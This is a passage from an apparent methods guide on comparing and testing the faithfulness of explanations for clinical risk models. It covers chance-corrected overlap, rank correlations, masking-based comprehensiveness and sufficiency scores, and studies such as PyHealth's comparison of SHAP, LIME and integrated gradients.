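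Before reading any explanations, the evaluator should list the units and write the rules for assigning items to them. Diagnosis codes are a good place to start because they come in levels. In the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), E78 covers disorders of blood fats and E78.5 is one entry within it. An evaluator can keep the full code, use its parent code, or use the broader groups of the Clinical Classifications Software (CCS). Palacios and colleagues used the parent code, counting any E78 code as dyslipidemia. PyHealth, the toolkit Wu and colleagues describe, translates between these systems and looks up a code's ancestors.

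A clinician still needs to review automatic groupings. The ATC system for drugs, for example, puts steroid tablets and steroid inhalers in different branches. Tablets raise blood sugar much more, so a unit for diabetes risk might reasonably leave inhalers out.

**Feature attributions.** Software often splits one item into several columns. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes a record with separate columns for "smoker: yes" and "smoker: no", both of which can receive credit for the same fact. Adding up the scores, with their plus and minus signs, fixes this for SHAP because its contributions are already parts of a total. However, opposite scores can cancel. If the latest HbA1c adds 8 points and an earlier one subtracts 7, their total is only 1, although the model relied heavily on both. The evaluator should therefore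 also record the sum of the absolute values, which is 15 in this example.

Grouping the scores after calculating them is safer than grouping the data beforehand, because that changes the model's input. When Hwang and colleagues grouped age into 12 bands and left the classifier unchanged, age fell from first to fifth in one person's SHAP ranking.

**Repeated measurements.** A patient may have ten HbA1c results, and a model may use their average, their slope or only the latest. The simplest rule assigns all of these to one HbA1c unit, but this can hide a real difference. When Palacios and colleagues gave a language model the outcome history from a single visit, it predicted all seven outcomes better from the latest visit than from the earliest. A good compromise is to compare by measurement first, then more strictly by measurement and time label, such as "latest", "earlier" or "trend".

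In explanatory subgraphs, nodes that represent items in the record translate directly into units. Links are harder, and there is no standard rule for them. If a link joins "steroid prescription" to "raised glucose", the evaluator can give its full weight to both units, split the weight between them, or keep the link as a separate item. Splitting keeps the total weight the same but loses the claim that the two items matter together, so the evaluator should also save the original link. Graphs of medical knowledge may also contain nodes, such as "insulin resistance", that appear nowhere in the patient's record. The evaluator should put these in an "unmatched" group and report its size, because silently dropping them would make the explanation look more grounded in the record than it was.

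Evaluators can extract the items a model cites in its rationale by asking for them in a table. Cedar's output gave the probability first, then a row for each cited value with its visit, direction and importance, then the free-text reasoning. A table is easy to check against the patient's chart, but asking for one may lead the model to cite more items than it otherwise would.

Palacios and colleagues counted a cited number as a match if it was within 0.5 or 5% of the true value, whichever was larger. This rule would accept an HbA1c of 6.9% when the true value was 7.3%, even though only 6.9% meets their treatment goal of below 7%. Setting a separate tolerance for each test would catch such errors.

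If the rationale is free text, two people can extract the items independently, without knowing which model wrote it. They should count an item only if it is given as a reason for this patient's risk. "Obesity is a known risk factor" doesn't count unless the rationale applies it to the patient, and "no family history" counts as a reason for lower risk. Vague phrases such as "metabolic syndrome" need a rule in advance because they could cover four or five items. A language model can do the extraction if people check its output on a sample that wasn't used to write its instructions. Palacios and colleagues used language models to extract social factors from clinical notes, but their reviewers revised the prompts as they checked, so the study has no agreement rate.

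**Direction.** Each citation should be labeled "raises", "lowers" or "unclear", relative to the probability of the stated outcome. Cedar's labels instead followed clinical harm, so for good outcomes, such as reaching a glucose target, "increases risk" meant a lower probability of the outcome. Cases with more "increases risk" labels had higher predicted probabilities for all three harmful outcomes and lower ones for all four good outcomes. An evaluator who took the labels literally would have recorded the wrong direction for the four good outcomes.

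The methods also define direction differently. SHAP measures it relative to the average prediction. In Patel's setup, a LIME coefficient was a slope, so a positive score for age meant that risk rises with age, not that this patient's age raised her risk. GNNExplainer's link weights have no direction. For Model B, the evaluator would have to mask each unit and see which way the prediction moves.

### How grouping changes agreement

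The same two explanations can seem to agree completely or hardly at all, depending on the size of the units. With the eight units in the running example, the explanations for models A and B include seven different items in total and share three of them (HbA1c, BMI and the steroid prescription), a Jaccard overlap of 0.43.

If the evaluator sorts the units into four broad groups (blood tests, body measurements, medication and background), both explanations cite all four, and the overlap rises to 1.00. If the evaluator instead treats each visit's measurement as a separate unit, and Model A used the latest HbA1c and BMI while Model B used earlier ones, the overlap falls to 0.11. Only one of the nine different items, the steroid prescription, then appears in both explanations.

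These figures are all valid, but they measure different things. For a clinical comparison, a sensible unit is the smallest item that would change what a doctor does. HbA1c and blood pressure lead to different treatments, so they should stay separate, while two HbA1c results from the same week can share a unit. Also reporting results for one finer and one coarser grouping shows how much they depend on the choice of unit.

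### Getting a probability from a language model

Masking tests need a numeric prediction that can change when part of the input is hidden. *TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared the three common ways to get one from a language model for predicting deaths in intensive care.

The simplest way to get a risk estimate is to ask the model to state a probability. This works with any model, but the answers tend to cluster on a few values. Seven numbers accounted for 75% of the estimates from the open model gpt-oss-120b and 87% of those from Qwen3-14B, also an open model. A small real effect may therefore leave the stated number unchanged or make it jump to the next common value.

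Another way is to read the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" as its next word. This gives a much finer scale, but the evaluator needs access to the model's internal probabilities. It also works badly if the model reasons first. After writing its reasoning, gpt-oss-120b assigned a probability of at least 99.98% to one answer for every patient. In 72% of cases the reasoning ended with an explicit verdict, so the final word just repeated it. With scores this extreme, masking an item either reverses the answer or appears to do nothing.

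The text before an answer can change the probability a model gives that answer, even when the model does no reasoning first. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on general-knowledge questions and kept each answer fixed. The average probability of the answers was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced them. The protocol should therefore fix the prompt and the exact point at which the evaluator reads the probability.

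The remaining option is to ask the model many times and count how often it predicts the outcome. This suits models that reason before answering, but it requires many answers. Jang and colleagues needed about 30 per patient before the method beat a single stated probability.

All three kinds of number may be poorly calibrated. A model is well calibrated if, among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% have the outcome. According to *CURA* (2026), most studies of clinical language models concentrate on how well the models rank patients and pay little attention to calibration. A model can rank patients well and still give numbers that are far too high. In a study by Kuo and colleagues, about 20% of the patients died. The cut-off that best balanced false positives and false negatives was 0.16 for the trained model and between 0.74 and 0.88 for GPT-5.3 Instant, depending on the prompt.

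Cedar had a similar problem. In the data, 8.9% of patients had hypertension, but when Cedar wrongly predicted it, it typically gave a probability between 60% and 72%. Palacios and colleagues think the model's reasoning reaches "high risk" and the model then outputs a high number without adjusting for how rare the outcome is. Its Brier score for hypertension (the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, so lower is better) was 0.436, compared with 0.080 for giving every patient the average risk.

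Recalibration fixes much of this. The evaluator uses training patients to learn how the model's numbers correspond to real risks, then corrects the test patients' predictions accordingly. This cut Cedar's Brier score for hypertension to 0.073. In a masking test, the evaluator must correct the predictions from both before and after masking, or the correction itself will create a difference between them. Converting the number into words can introduce further error, since *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that language models describe likelihoods fairly consistently but inaccurately.

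The protocol must also state which number the explanation is supposed to explain. Cedar's final score averages results from several calls to the model, but its cited evidence comes from the first call, and the masking tests repeated only that call. The tests therefore examined the reasons for the first estimate, not for the final score.

### Models of unequal accuracy

If one model is much less accurate than another, a difference between their explanations is hard to interpret. The weaker model may have missed useful evidence, so its explanation could differ and still be faithful. In the brain haemorrhage study, the rank correlation between the trained model's SHAP values and GPT-5.3 Instant's own ranking of the 18 variables was only 0.32 to 0.47. But the trained model had a higher AUROC, 0.91 against 0.86 to 0.87. GPT-5.3 Instant's ranking was also general rather than specific to individual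 predictions, so the low correlation is weak evidence about whether either explanation was faithful.

Poor accuracy can also distort comparisons between explanation methods. Fan and colleagues found that a method based on attention weights was usually the most faithful, but not for one model that predicted length of stay. That model was right 24% of the time, compared with about 58% for the other two. They suspect that inadequate training caused the exception.

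The protocol should therefore set a maximum accuracy gap between models and require AUROC and calibration results next to every comparison of explanations. An evaluator can also limit the comparison to patients for whom the models predict similar risks, as they do in the running example. This removes the most obvious reason for the explanations to differ, but it excludes the patients on whom the models disagree, and those are the patients for whom a doctor would most need a reliable explanation.

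## Measuring agreement between models and between explanation methods

Once translated into evidence units, two explanations of the same prediction are two lists, and comparing them is mostly counting. Different counting methods can give quite different results for the same patient, and some make random lists appear to agree.

### Overlap, and how much of it is chance

Jaccard overlap suits explanations that cite items in no reliable order, as many rationales and subgraphs do. In the running example, the overlap is 0.43 between models A and B, 0.67 between A and C (four of six items shared), and 0.25 between B and C (two of eight).

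Two random lists would share 3.125 items (25/8) on average, which is the baseline for these figures. Models A and B share three, so they agree no better than chance. Models B and C share two, the fewest possible here, so their overlap of 0.25 indicates maximum disagreement rather than weak agreement.

A simple correction puts chance at zero:

corrected overlap = (shared items − chance average) ÷ (list length − chance average)

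Identical lists score 1, and lists that share fewer items than expected by chance score below 0. A and B score (3 − 3.125) ÷ (5 − 3.125) = −0.07, A and C score 0.47, and B and C score −0.60. When both lists have the same length, the score equals Cohen's kappa for whether each explanation cites each item, so standard statistical software can calculate it.

Results from one patient are weak evidence of agreement, even after correction. Of the 56 possible lists of five, 16 share at least four items with Model A's list, so random explanations would match at least as well as A and C do in 29% of patients. Averaging over many patients reduces this problem. With 500 patients, the average number of shared items for random lists would almost always fall between 3.06 and 3.19, so an observed average of 3.3 would be good evidence of real agreement.

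Random lists are also a weak baseline. If two models cite HbA1c and body-mass index for nearly everyone, their lists will overlap more than random ones even if neither explanation has much to do with the individual patient. A stricter baseline pairs Model A's explanation of one patient with Model B's explanation of a different patient. If same-patient pairs agree no more than these mismatched pairs, the agreement reflects general risk factors for diabetes rather than anything specific to the patient.

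### Agreement on order

Spearman's correlation compares two complete rankings of the same items, so it suits feature attributions, which give every input a score. If *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks and *n* is the number of items, the correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)). It ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Kendall's correlation is the share of item pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

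Models A and C share four items and rank them in the same order, except that C puts age before fasting glucose. Five of the six pairs of items are in the same order in both models, so Kendall's correlation is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67, while Spearman's is 0.80. Kendall's is easier to interpret. Spearman's squares the differences in rank, so one item that moves a long way can dominate the result.

Both figures overstate the agreement between A and C because they leave out items that only one model cites. For example, Model C ranks family history second, but Model A doesn't cite it. To include such items, the evaluator can give all of a model's uncited items the same rank, below the cited ones. Here that rank is 7, the average of places 6, 7 and 8. Spearman's correlation for A and C then falls to 0.58. With only eight items, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant, so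 this figure also needs averaging over many patients.

Rank-biased overlap is useful when the top of a list matters most. It takes the fraction of items two lists share at depth one, then at depth two, and so on, and averages them with less weight at each step. The parameter *p* controls how quickly the weights shrink; with *p* = 0.8, each depth counts 80% as much as the one before. For A and B the fractions are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 3/5. With the weights scaled to add up to 1 over these five depths, the score is 0.63, about twice the 0.32 that random lists would average.

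The same two explanations score at chance on one measure and well above chance on another because both models rank HbA1c first. Without HbA1c, the rank-biased overlap of the remaining four items falls to 0.16, while chance stays at about 0.32. The higher score correctly reflects agreement on the top item, but nearly all of the score comes from that item.

| Pair | Shared items | Jaccard overlap | Corrected overlap | Spearman, uncited items tied | Rank-biased overlap |
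|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 0.43 | −0.07 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| A and C | 4 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| B and C | 2 | 0.25 | −0.60 | −0.05 | 0.60 |
| Chance average | 3.1 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |

### Agreement on direction

Two explanations can list the same feature but give it opposite effects on the prediction, and Jaccard overlap would still count this as agreement. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* used LIME to explain five models' output for the same representative patient with cirrhosis. The liver enzyme GGT was among the top five features for both the random forest and the logistic regression, but it counted towards cirrhosis in the random forest and against it in the logistic regression.

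Direction agreement is the share of common items that both explanations label the same way, as raising or lowering the risk. It also needs a chance correction, because most items cited for a high-risk patient will raise the risk. If 90% of the labels in each explanation are "raises", the labels will match 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement.

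### Why SHAP and LIME agree in some studies and not in others

Explanation methods sometimes conflict, which Krishna and colleagues call the "disagreement problem", and there is no accepted rule for choosing between them. Three clinical studies from 2026 compared SHAP with LIME and got very different results, largely because they compared different things.

The hepatitis C study used 615 records with 12 features and trained five types of model to distinguish blood donors from patients with hepatitis, fibrosis or cirrhosis. For each model and disease stage, it counted how many of the top five SHAP features were also in LIME's top five. The overlap ranged from one to four features. Two random lists would share 2.1 on average, so the lowest overlap was below chance. The average overlap was 4.0 for the random forest and 2.5 for the logistic regression. Corrected for chance, these are 0.66 and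 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full overlap.

However, the comparison was uneven because each model had one SHAP ranking, averaged over 50 patients and all four stages, while each LIME list described one patient at one stage. For example, LIME ranked age in the top five for the hepatitis patient in both the random forest and XGBoost, another model built from many decision trees. Age was missing from both models' overall SHAP lists, so the study counted a disagreement. But when the study calculated SHAP values for the hepatitis stage alone, age was in the top four for both models. At least some of the disagreement therefore came from comparing an average with an individual case.

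*Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* (Li, 2026) compared two methods of explaining a logistic regression, using data on 2,169 patients and 15 features. Both methods ranked left ventricular ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat) first, diabetes second and age third. Two random rankings of the 15 features would have a 1 in 2,730 chance of sharing the same top three in the same order.

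The conditions strongly favored agreement, though. A logistic regression adds up separate contributions from each feature, so there are no interactions for the two methods to handle differently. Ejection fraction was about twice as important as the next feature, and most of the features were only weakly correlated. Li also averaged the LIME weights over 50 patients. The rankings first differed at fourth place, where SHAP had hypertension and LIME had anemia. For one patient shown separately, LIME put age first and ejection fraction third. The methods can agree about what a simple model relies on overall, but a clinician looking at one patient could still see a different order.

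*Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* found much less agreement, using 353,680 records and 12 features. The highest correlation between any two methods was 0.24, for SHAP and LIME, according to its results and conclusion, although its introduction gives 0.11. Permutation importance (the loss of accuracy when a feature's values are shuffled) had a correlation of 0.15 with LIME and −0.46 with SHAP. With 12 features, a correlation must reach 0.58 in either direction to be statistically significant, and none did. Two of the printed p-values can't both be right, because the larger correlation has the larger p-value. The rankings failed to match, but 12 features are too few to show that the methods are unrelated.

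High blood pressure showed the most extreme disagreement, ranking first by SHAP, eighth by LIME and twelfth by permutation importance. The 11-place gap between SHAP and permutation importance accounts for more than a quarter of the squared rank differences behind the correlation of −0.46. The study attributes the disagreement to interactions and correlated features. SHAP includes high blood pressure's combined effect with high cholesterol in its score, while LIME's straight-line approximation can miss such combinations. Permutation importance shuffles the blood pressure values, but the model can still recover much of the information from related features, so its accuracy hardly falls.

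HbA1c and glucose results were missing from 72% of the training records, and the researchers filled the gaps with the median. Shuffling a column that mostly contains one value changes little, so HbA1c had almost no permutation importance. Yet a model trained only on patients with complete results reached an AUROC of 0.98.

The study also proposes a clinical system that would warn doctors when a feature's SHAP and permutation ranks differ by more than three places. For every patient without HbA1c and glucose results, it would flag 10 of the 12 features. Two random rankings would trigger about six flags, so the methods disagree more than chance would explain, but a warning on nearly every feature would not help a doctor. The system calculates SHAP values from a random forest, which is only one of the three models behind the prediction. If the study's comparison did the same, part of the disagreement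 was between models rather than between explanation methods.

### Equally accurate models that rely on different features

In an extreme case of the Rashomon effect, models that make identical predictions can have very different faithful explanations. If HbA1c and fasting glucose, rescaled to the same units, were always equal, three models using the scores 2 × HbA1c, 2 × glucose, and HbA1c + glucose would give every patient the same prediction, so no test of accuracy could distinguish them. But SHAP would attribute the prediction entirely to HbA1c in the first model, entirely to glucose in the second, and equally to both in the third.

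Real measurements are never perfectly equal, but many are close enough to have a similar effect. Details of the training then determine which model results. A common penalty on large weights pushes a logistic regression towards sharing the credit evenly between two such measurements, while a decision tree may split on either one because of a tiny difference in the data. Merging the two into one unit, such as "blood sugar", would make the explanations identical. If merging them sharply increases agreement, the models probably rely on different measurements of the same thing.

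The hepatitis C study tests how much model type affects SHAP rankings. The rankings from its three tree-based models had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 with one another, but 0.52 to 0.64 with those from logistic regression and a support vector machine (which separates groups with a boundary as far as possible from both). All five models ranked the liver enzyme AST first. The study kept every model's settings fixed and attributes the differences to model type.

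The choice of SHAP algorithm may also have caused some models to agree closely. The study used an exact algorithm for the tree-based models and a sampling approximation for the other two, so the models that agreed closely also shared an algorithm. Running the sampling approximation on all five models would have shown whether this mattered.

The same difficulty is more obvious in Xu, Lee and colleagues' *Beyond Feature Importance* (2025), which predicted muscle rigidity after a stroke using data from 519,000 hospital stays. Five models using the same 73 features had similar AUROCs, from 0.70 to 0.74. Logistic regression's top ten features included eight of XGBoost's top ten, but only five of Graphormer's and three of GATv2's, both of which are graph-based models. Two random lists of ten features would share 1.4 on average.

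Xu and colleagues used attention weights to explain the graph-based models and SHAP to explain the others, so differences between the resulting feature lists don't necessarily mean that graph-based models rely on different features to predict stroke. They also published two lists for GATv2. One ranks features by the attention the model gives them when it combines everything into a prediction, and the other by how much they feed into other features. The two lists have only one feature in common. With the second list, GATv2's overlap with logistic regression rises from three features to six. The lists measure different things, so they needn't match, but the choice between them affects the overlap more than many changes of model would.

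### Retraining the same model

A cleaner way to study the effect of the model is to retrain it with a new random seed and change nothing else. In *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022) trained ten neural networks for each task with different seeds and ten with the training data in a different order, then compared their SHAP values. Their consistency score is low when a classifier can easily identify which network produced an explanation.

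Networks trained to predict high HbA1c had nearly the same accuracy (83%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points) and a consistency score of 0.59. Those trained to predict death from critical-care records had a score of only 0.02, although their performance also varied more. A classifier can detect small, regular differences that no clinician would notice, so a score of 0.02 doesn't mean that the networks' top-five lists had nothing in common.

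Watson and colleagues also trained groups of networks together, with a penalty when their explanations were easy to tell apart. This raised the score for the HbA1c task from 0.59 to 0.94, but accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. They consider the result worthwhile, but this is a large loss of accuracy for most clinical uses, since doctors would get more consistent explanations of less accurate predictions.

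In *Evaluating Counterfactual Robustness Across Independently Trained Predictive Models*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Emekçi (2026) studied counterfactual explanations, which describe small changes to a patient's record that would change the prediction. Emekçi trained five XGBoost models, differing only in their random seeds, to predict readmission to hospital within 30 days, then selected 50 patients whom all five correctly identified. For each patient, the DiCE software generated three counterfactuals per model, changing only the length of stay and the numbers of laboratory tests, procedures and medications.

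Counterfactuals from different models had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.51 in the features they changed. When several models changed the same feature, 81% of the changes went in the more common direction. Emekçi concludes that the models disagree mainly about which features to change. Both figures are less impressive when compared with chance. If every counterfactual changed two of the four features, choosing them at random would give an average overlap of 0.39. The share of changes in the more common direction can't fall below 50%, and it would average 69% if the directions of five changes were chosen at random.

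The overlap figure also can't show how much disagreement came from retraining. DiCE is designed to make its suggestions differ from one another, so counterfactuals from a single model would disagree too, and Emekçi did not measure by how much. Another result avoids this problem because it comes from testing each counterfactual on all five models. Only 27% changed the prediction in every model. A patient told "your predicted risk would be low if this were different" would often get another answer after a routine retraining.

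### Finding the source of a disagreement

These studies are hard to interpret mainly because they changed several things at once. An evaluator can avoid this by changing one thing at a time and measuring agreement after each change, using the same patients and list length. The figures below are invented examples for a tree-based model and a logistic regression that both use tabular data.

| Comparison | What differs | Average corrected overlap |
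|---|---|---|
| SHAP run twice on one trained tree-based model | Random sampling in SHAP | 0.92 |
| SHAP on two tree-based models trained with different seeds | Sampling and training seed | 0.78 |
| SHAP and LIME on one trained tree-based model | Sampling and explanation method | 0.60 |
| SHAP on the tree-based model and the logistic regression | Sampling, training run and model family | 0.35 |

Sampling lowers agreement by 0.08 from a perfect score of 1. Retraining lowers it by another 0.14 (0.92 − 0.78), and changing the explanation method lowers it by 0.32 (0.92 − 0.60). Changing the model family lowers it by 0.43, measured from 0.78 because a new family always involves a new training run. The evaluator should also run LIME twice on the same model, or its random variation will count as a difference between methods.

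The four losses add up to 0.97. If they are independent, comparing SHAP on the tree-based model with LIME on the logistic regression should give a corrected overlap of about 0.03. A result far from that means the effects depend on one another. For example, SHAP and LIME might agree closely on the logistic regression but not on the tree-based model. A single figure for the effect of the method would then be misleading, and the evaluator should report the effect separately for each model family.

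Each kind of loss calls for a different response:

- **Sampling:** draw more samples until repeated runs agree.
- **Retraining:** explain several retrained models and report how often each item makes the top five.
- **Explanation method:** check that both methods use the same baseline and describe the same patient, then test which one is more faithful to the model.
- **Model family:** merge closely related items and measure again. Any difference that remains may be a real difference in what the models use.

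In the running example, each model has a different kind of explanation. A has SHAP values, B has a subgraph and C has a rationale. To separate the effect of the model from that of the method, the evaluator needs one method that works on all three. The simplest is to mask each of the eight units in turn and rank them by how much the prediction changes. Comparing A's SHAP list with A's masking list isolates the effect of the explanation method. Comparing the masking lists for A and B isolates the effect of the model, except that some of the difference may come from hiding items differently in each model. Comparing B's masking list with its subgraph shows how much the subgraph adds to the disagreement.

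Single-unit masking takes nine predictions per patient for each model, including the original, or 4,500 for 500 patients. However, it misses duplicated information. If HbA1c and fasting glucose carry the same signal, masking either one alone may barely change the prediction, and both will rank too low. Calculating exact Shapley values for the eight units avoids this by testing every combination, but it takes 256 predictions per patient, or 128,000 in total. That is practical for models A and B. For a language model, the evaluator could use single-unit masking on all 500 patients and calculate exact Shapley values for a random 50 to check whether the two rankings agree.

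## Testing the faithfulness of feature attributions

When SHAP and LIME rank a patient's risk factors differently, a masking test can at least partly show which ranking describes the model. The test hides the factors a ranking cites and checks whether the model's prediction changes, as it should if the model relied on them. Counting the factors the two rankings share cannot show which one is right, because it compares the rankings only with each other.

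### Masking step by step

For one patient and one explanation, the evaluator does the following:

1. Run the model on the full record and note the predicted risk.
2. Take the items the explanation ranks highest, up to the number the protocol allows.
3. Mask those items, run the model again and note the new risk.
4. Restore them, mask everything else and run the model once more.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with random sets of the same size.

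DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, set out what are now the standard scores for steps 3 and 4. If *m* is the model's predicted probability, *x* the full record and *r* the cited items, then:

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low score means the cited items are sufficient, so "sufficiency gap" is clearer.

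In the running example, Model A gives the patient a risk of 0.32, and SHAP ranks HbA1c, body-mass index and fasting glucose highest. Masking all three lowers the risk to 0.12, so comprehensiveness is 0.20. Keeping only those three gives a risk of 0.29, so the sufficiency gap is 0.03. These three features account for most of what raises her predicted risk, and the other five add little.

The evaluator can judge whether 0.20 is a large drop by comparing it with the drops from other sets of three units. Eight units form only 56 such sets, so the evaluator can test them all. If the average drop were 0.06 and only one set lowered the risk by more than 0.20, SHAP's set would be the second most influential. For longer records, testing 20 random sets per patient is more practical.

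The model must stay the same throughout a faithfulness test. DeYoung and colleagues contrast their scores with a method called ROAR, which retrains the model after removing features. A model retrained without HbA1c might learn to use fasting glucose instead. Its accuracy would then reflect the information available in the data, which may differ from the information the original model used.

### Reading the scores

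For risk predictions, evaluators should always calculate *m* as the probability of the stated outcome, which here is diabetes. *ERASER* instead defines *m* as the probability of whichever class the model chose. With a cut-off of 50%, a diabetes risk of 0.32 counts as a prediction of "no diabetes" with a probability of 0.68. Masking the three items raises that probability to 0.88, so comprehensiveness under this definition is −0.20 and a good explanation appears to fail.

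Items that lower the predicted risk cause a similar problem. If they are masked together with items that raise it, the opposite effects cancel, just as opposite SHAP scores cancel in a total. It is better to mask the two kinds separately. The predicted risk should then fall when the risk-raising items are masked and rise when the risk-lowering items are masked. The sufficiency gap can also be negative. If the uncited items were holding the patient's predicted risk down, keeping only the cited ones might raise it to 0.40, a gap of −0.08.

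The two scores are most useful together. Suppose an explanation cites HbA1c but omits fasting glucose, which carries much the same information. Masking HbA1c barely changes the prediction, so comprehensiveness is low, but HbA1c alone nearly reproduces the prediction, so the sufficiency gap is small. The explanation is incomplete rather than wrong. Low comprehensiveness with a large sufficiency gap is worse, because it suggests the model relied mainly on items the explanation didn't cite. Both scores also depend on what replaces the masked items, and masking can create records unlike any real patient's.

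The drop at a single cut-off doesn't depend on the order of the items above it. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also average the drop over several cut-offs, masking the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They count masking nothing as one more cut-off, with a drop of zero. For the patient in the running example, suppose that masking the top one, two, three, four and five items lowers the predicted risk by 0.10, 0.16, 0.20, 0.21 and 0.22. Including the zero, the average is 0.89 ÷ 6, or 0.148. If another method listed the same top three items in reverse order, the first two drops might be only 0.03 and 0.09. Its score at three items would still be 0.20, but its average would be 0.125.

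These scores can conflict with human judgment about which evidence matters. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found that LIME's word rankings were barely better than random rankings at matching the passages people had marked (0.280 against 0.259, where 1 is a perfect match). Attention weights matched them much better, at 0.417. But removing LIME's top words reduced the model's confidence by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random words. A reviewer choosing by eye would probably have preferred attention, even though it was less faithful than LIME.

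### The PyHealth comparison

In March 2026, Fan and colleagues ran these tests on hospital records from MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible research database. They trained three networks for each of three prediction tasks, giving nine pairs of model and task. The tasks were predicting death, length of stay, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The networks were StageNet, which is recurrent; a Transformer, which uses attention; and StageAttn, which adds an attention layer to StageNet.

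They compared six explanation methods with a baseline that highlighted features at random. Besides SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, they used three methods that work from the network's internal calculations:

- DeepLIFT compares the network's activity for the patient with its activity for a reference input, and passes the differences back layer by layer. It is fast, but can give different scores for two networks that always produce the same output.
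- GIM adjusts the gradients (how steeply the output responds to each part of the network) to allow for "self-repair", in which later parts of an attention-based model compensate for a change in an earlier part.
- Chefer, which takes its name from its lead inventor, weights the model's attention scores by their gradients. It works only on models with attention, so it covered six of the nine pairs.

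| Method | Beat random highlighting | Beat integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Chefer did best on the models it applied to, and integrated gradients was the most reliable method that worked on every model. DeepLIFT and LIME each did worse than random highlighting in three of nine pairs. A method no better than random would win at least six of the nine about a quarter of the time, but would win all nine only one time in 512. These odds are rough because the pairs share patients and tasks, but the evidence of beating chance is still much stronger for integrated gradients and SHAP than for LIME or DeepLIFT.

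The table counts wins without showing their size, and the score behind it depends mostly on comprehensiveness. Fan and colleagues multiplied comprehensiveness by (1 − sufficiency), which gives 0.20 × 0.97 = 0.194 for the patient in the running example. Increasing the sufficiency gap from 0.03 to 0.15 would lower the score to 0.17, as would reducing comprehensiveness from 0.20 to 0.175. If comprehensiveness is negative, a larger sufficiency gap even improves the score. Evaluators should report comprehensiveness and sufficiency separately.

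The ketoacidosis results need particular care because all three models were poor at picking out the few patients who had the condition. Their predictions were right more than 99.5% of the time, but their F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms, were at most 0.17. If the faithfulness scores were calculated for the predicted class, as in the original formulas, they mostly tested explanations of predictions that a patient would not have ketoacidosis.

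Fan and colleagues estimate that LIME would take 64 hours to explain all 137,778 samples in the mortality task, and SHAP would take 300. Integrated gradients was 36% faster than LIME. Chefer was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients, so it would take roughly three hours for the whole cohort. Fan and colleagues recommend against using SHAP and LIME for deep clinical models.

That advice makes sense for LIME, and for SHAP when explaining a whole cohort. It is less convincing for SHAP when a doctor is looking at one patient, because 300 hours works out to about eight seconds per prediction, and SHAP beat random highlighting every time. The 300-hour estimate is for Kernel SHAP, a sampling version that works on any model, so it does not apply to the faster, exact algorithm for tree-based models.

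The study also suggests choosing a model partly for how well it can be explained. Adding attention to StageNet made it possible to use Chefer, with a small loss of accuracy. The AUROC fell from 0.958 to 0.944 for death and from 0.860 to 0.845 for ketoacidosis, while accuracy on length of stay hardly changed. A hospital might accept that loss for a faster and more faithful explanation.

### Whether the rankings carry over

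LIME came last in this comparison but did particularly well in *ERASER*. The two studies used very different models and data, and Fan and colleagues ran LIME with only 200 altered copies per prediction, which may be too few for a long patient record. More copies might have helped, but would have taken longer.

DeepLIFT's record also varies. In *Advancing Explainable AI in Medicine*, Metsch (2025) developed BenchXAI, a benchmark that covers clinical data, medical images and signals, and molecular data. It repeats each evaluation over many random splits of the data into training and test sets. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients performed consistently well. However, Metsch left attention-based models to future work, and all three of DeepLIFT's losses to random highlighting in the PyHealth study involved such models. Fan and colleagues suspect that self-repair interferes with DeepLIFT's layer-by-layer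 calculation. Together, the two studies support using DeepLIFT on networks without attention and testing it carefully on networks with attention.

A ranking of methods can also depend on a single training run. *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods* compares six attribution methods on models that predict cancer survival, and it trains 50 models for each type of cancer to guard against this. A hospital evaluating one finished model has a simpler task because it only needs to know which method is faithful to that model on the hospital's patients.

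### Testing faithfulness before interpreting disagreement

Two methods can disagree simply because one is unfaithful to the model. Suppose LIME's top three items for Model A are age, smoking and blood pressure, and masking them lowers the predicted risk by 0.05, slightly less than masking a random set does on average. Masking SHAP's top three, which are all different from LIME's, lowers it by 0.20. The evaluator doesn't need to look for hidden interactions or competing clinical explanations to account for this disagreement. If the same pattern held across the 500 test patients, the evaluator should set LIME aside for this model.

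Evaluators should test faithfulness before interpreting agreement scores. Disagreement between two feature lists deserves more study if both clearly beat random lists, but even high overlap is uninformative about the model if neither does. In three of the nine PyHealth pairs, comparing LIME with integrated gradients would have meant comparing a useful explanation with one that did worse than random highlighting.

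An earlier study, *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2024), tested explanations from models that predicted whether a patient on an adult ward would trigger a deterioration alert. The hospital's system recorded the measurement that later set off each alert, so the researchers could check whether it matched the top feature in the explanation. The match rate ranged from 47% to 80%, and they concluded that the explanations were not trustworthy enough to guide treatment.

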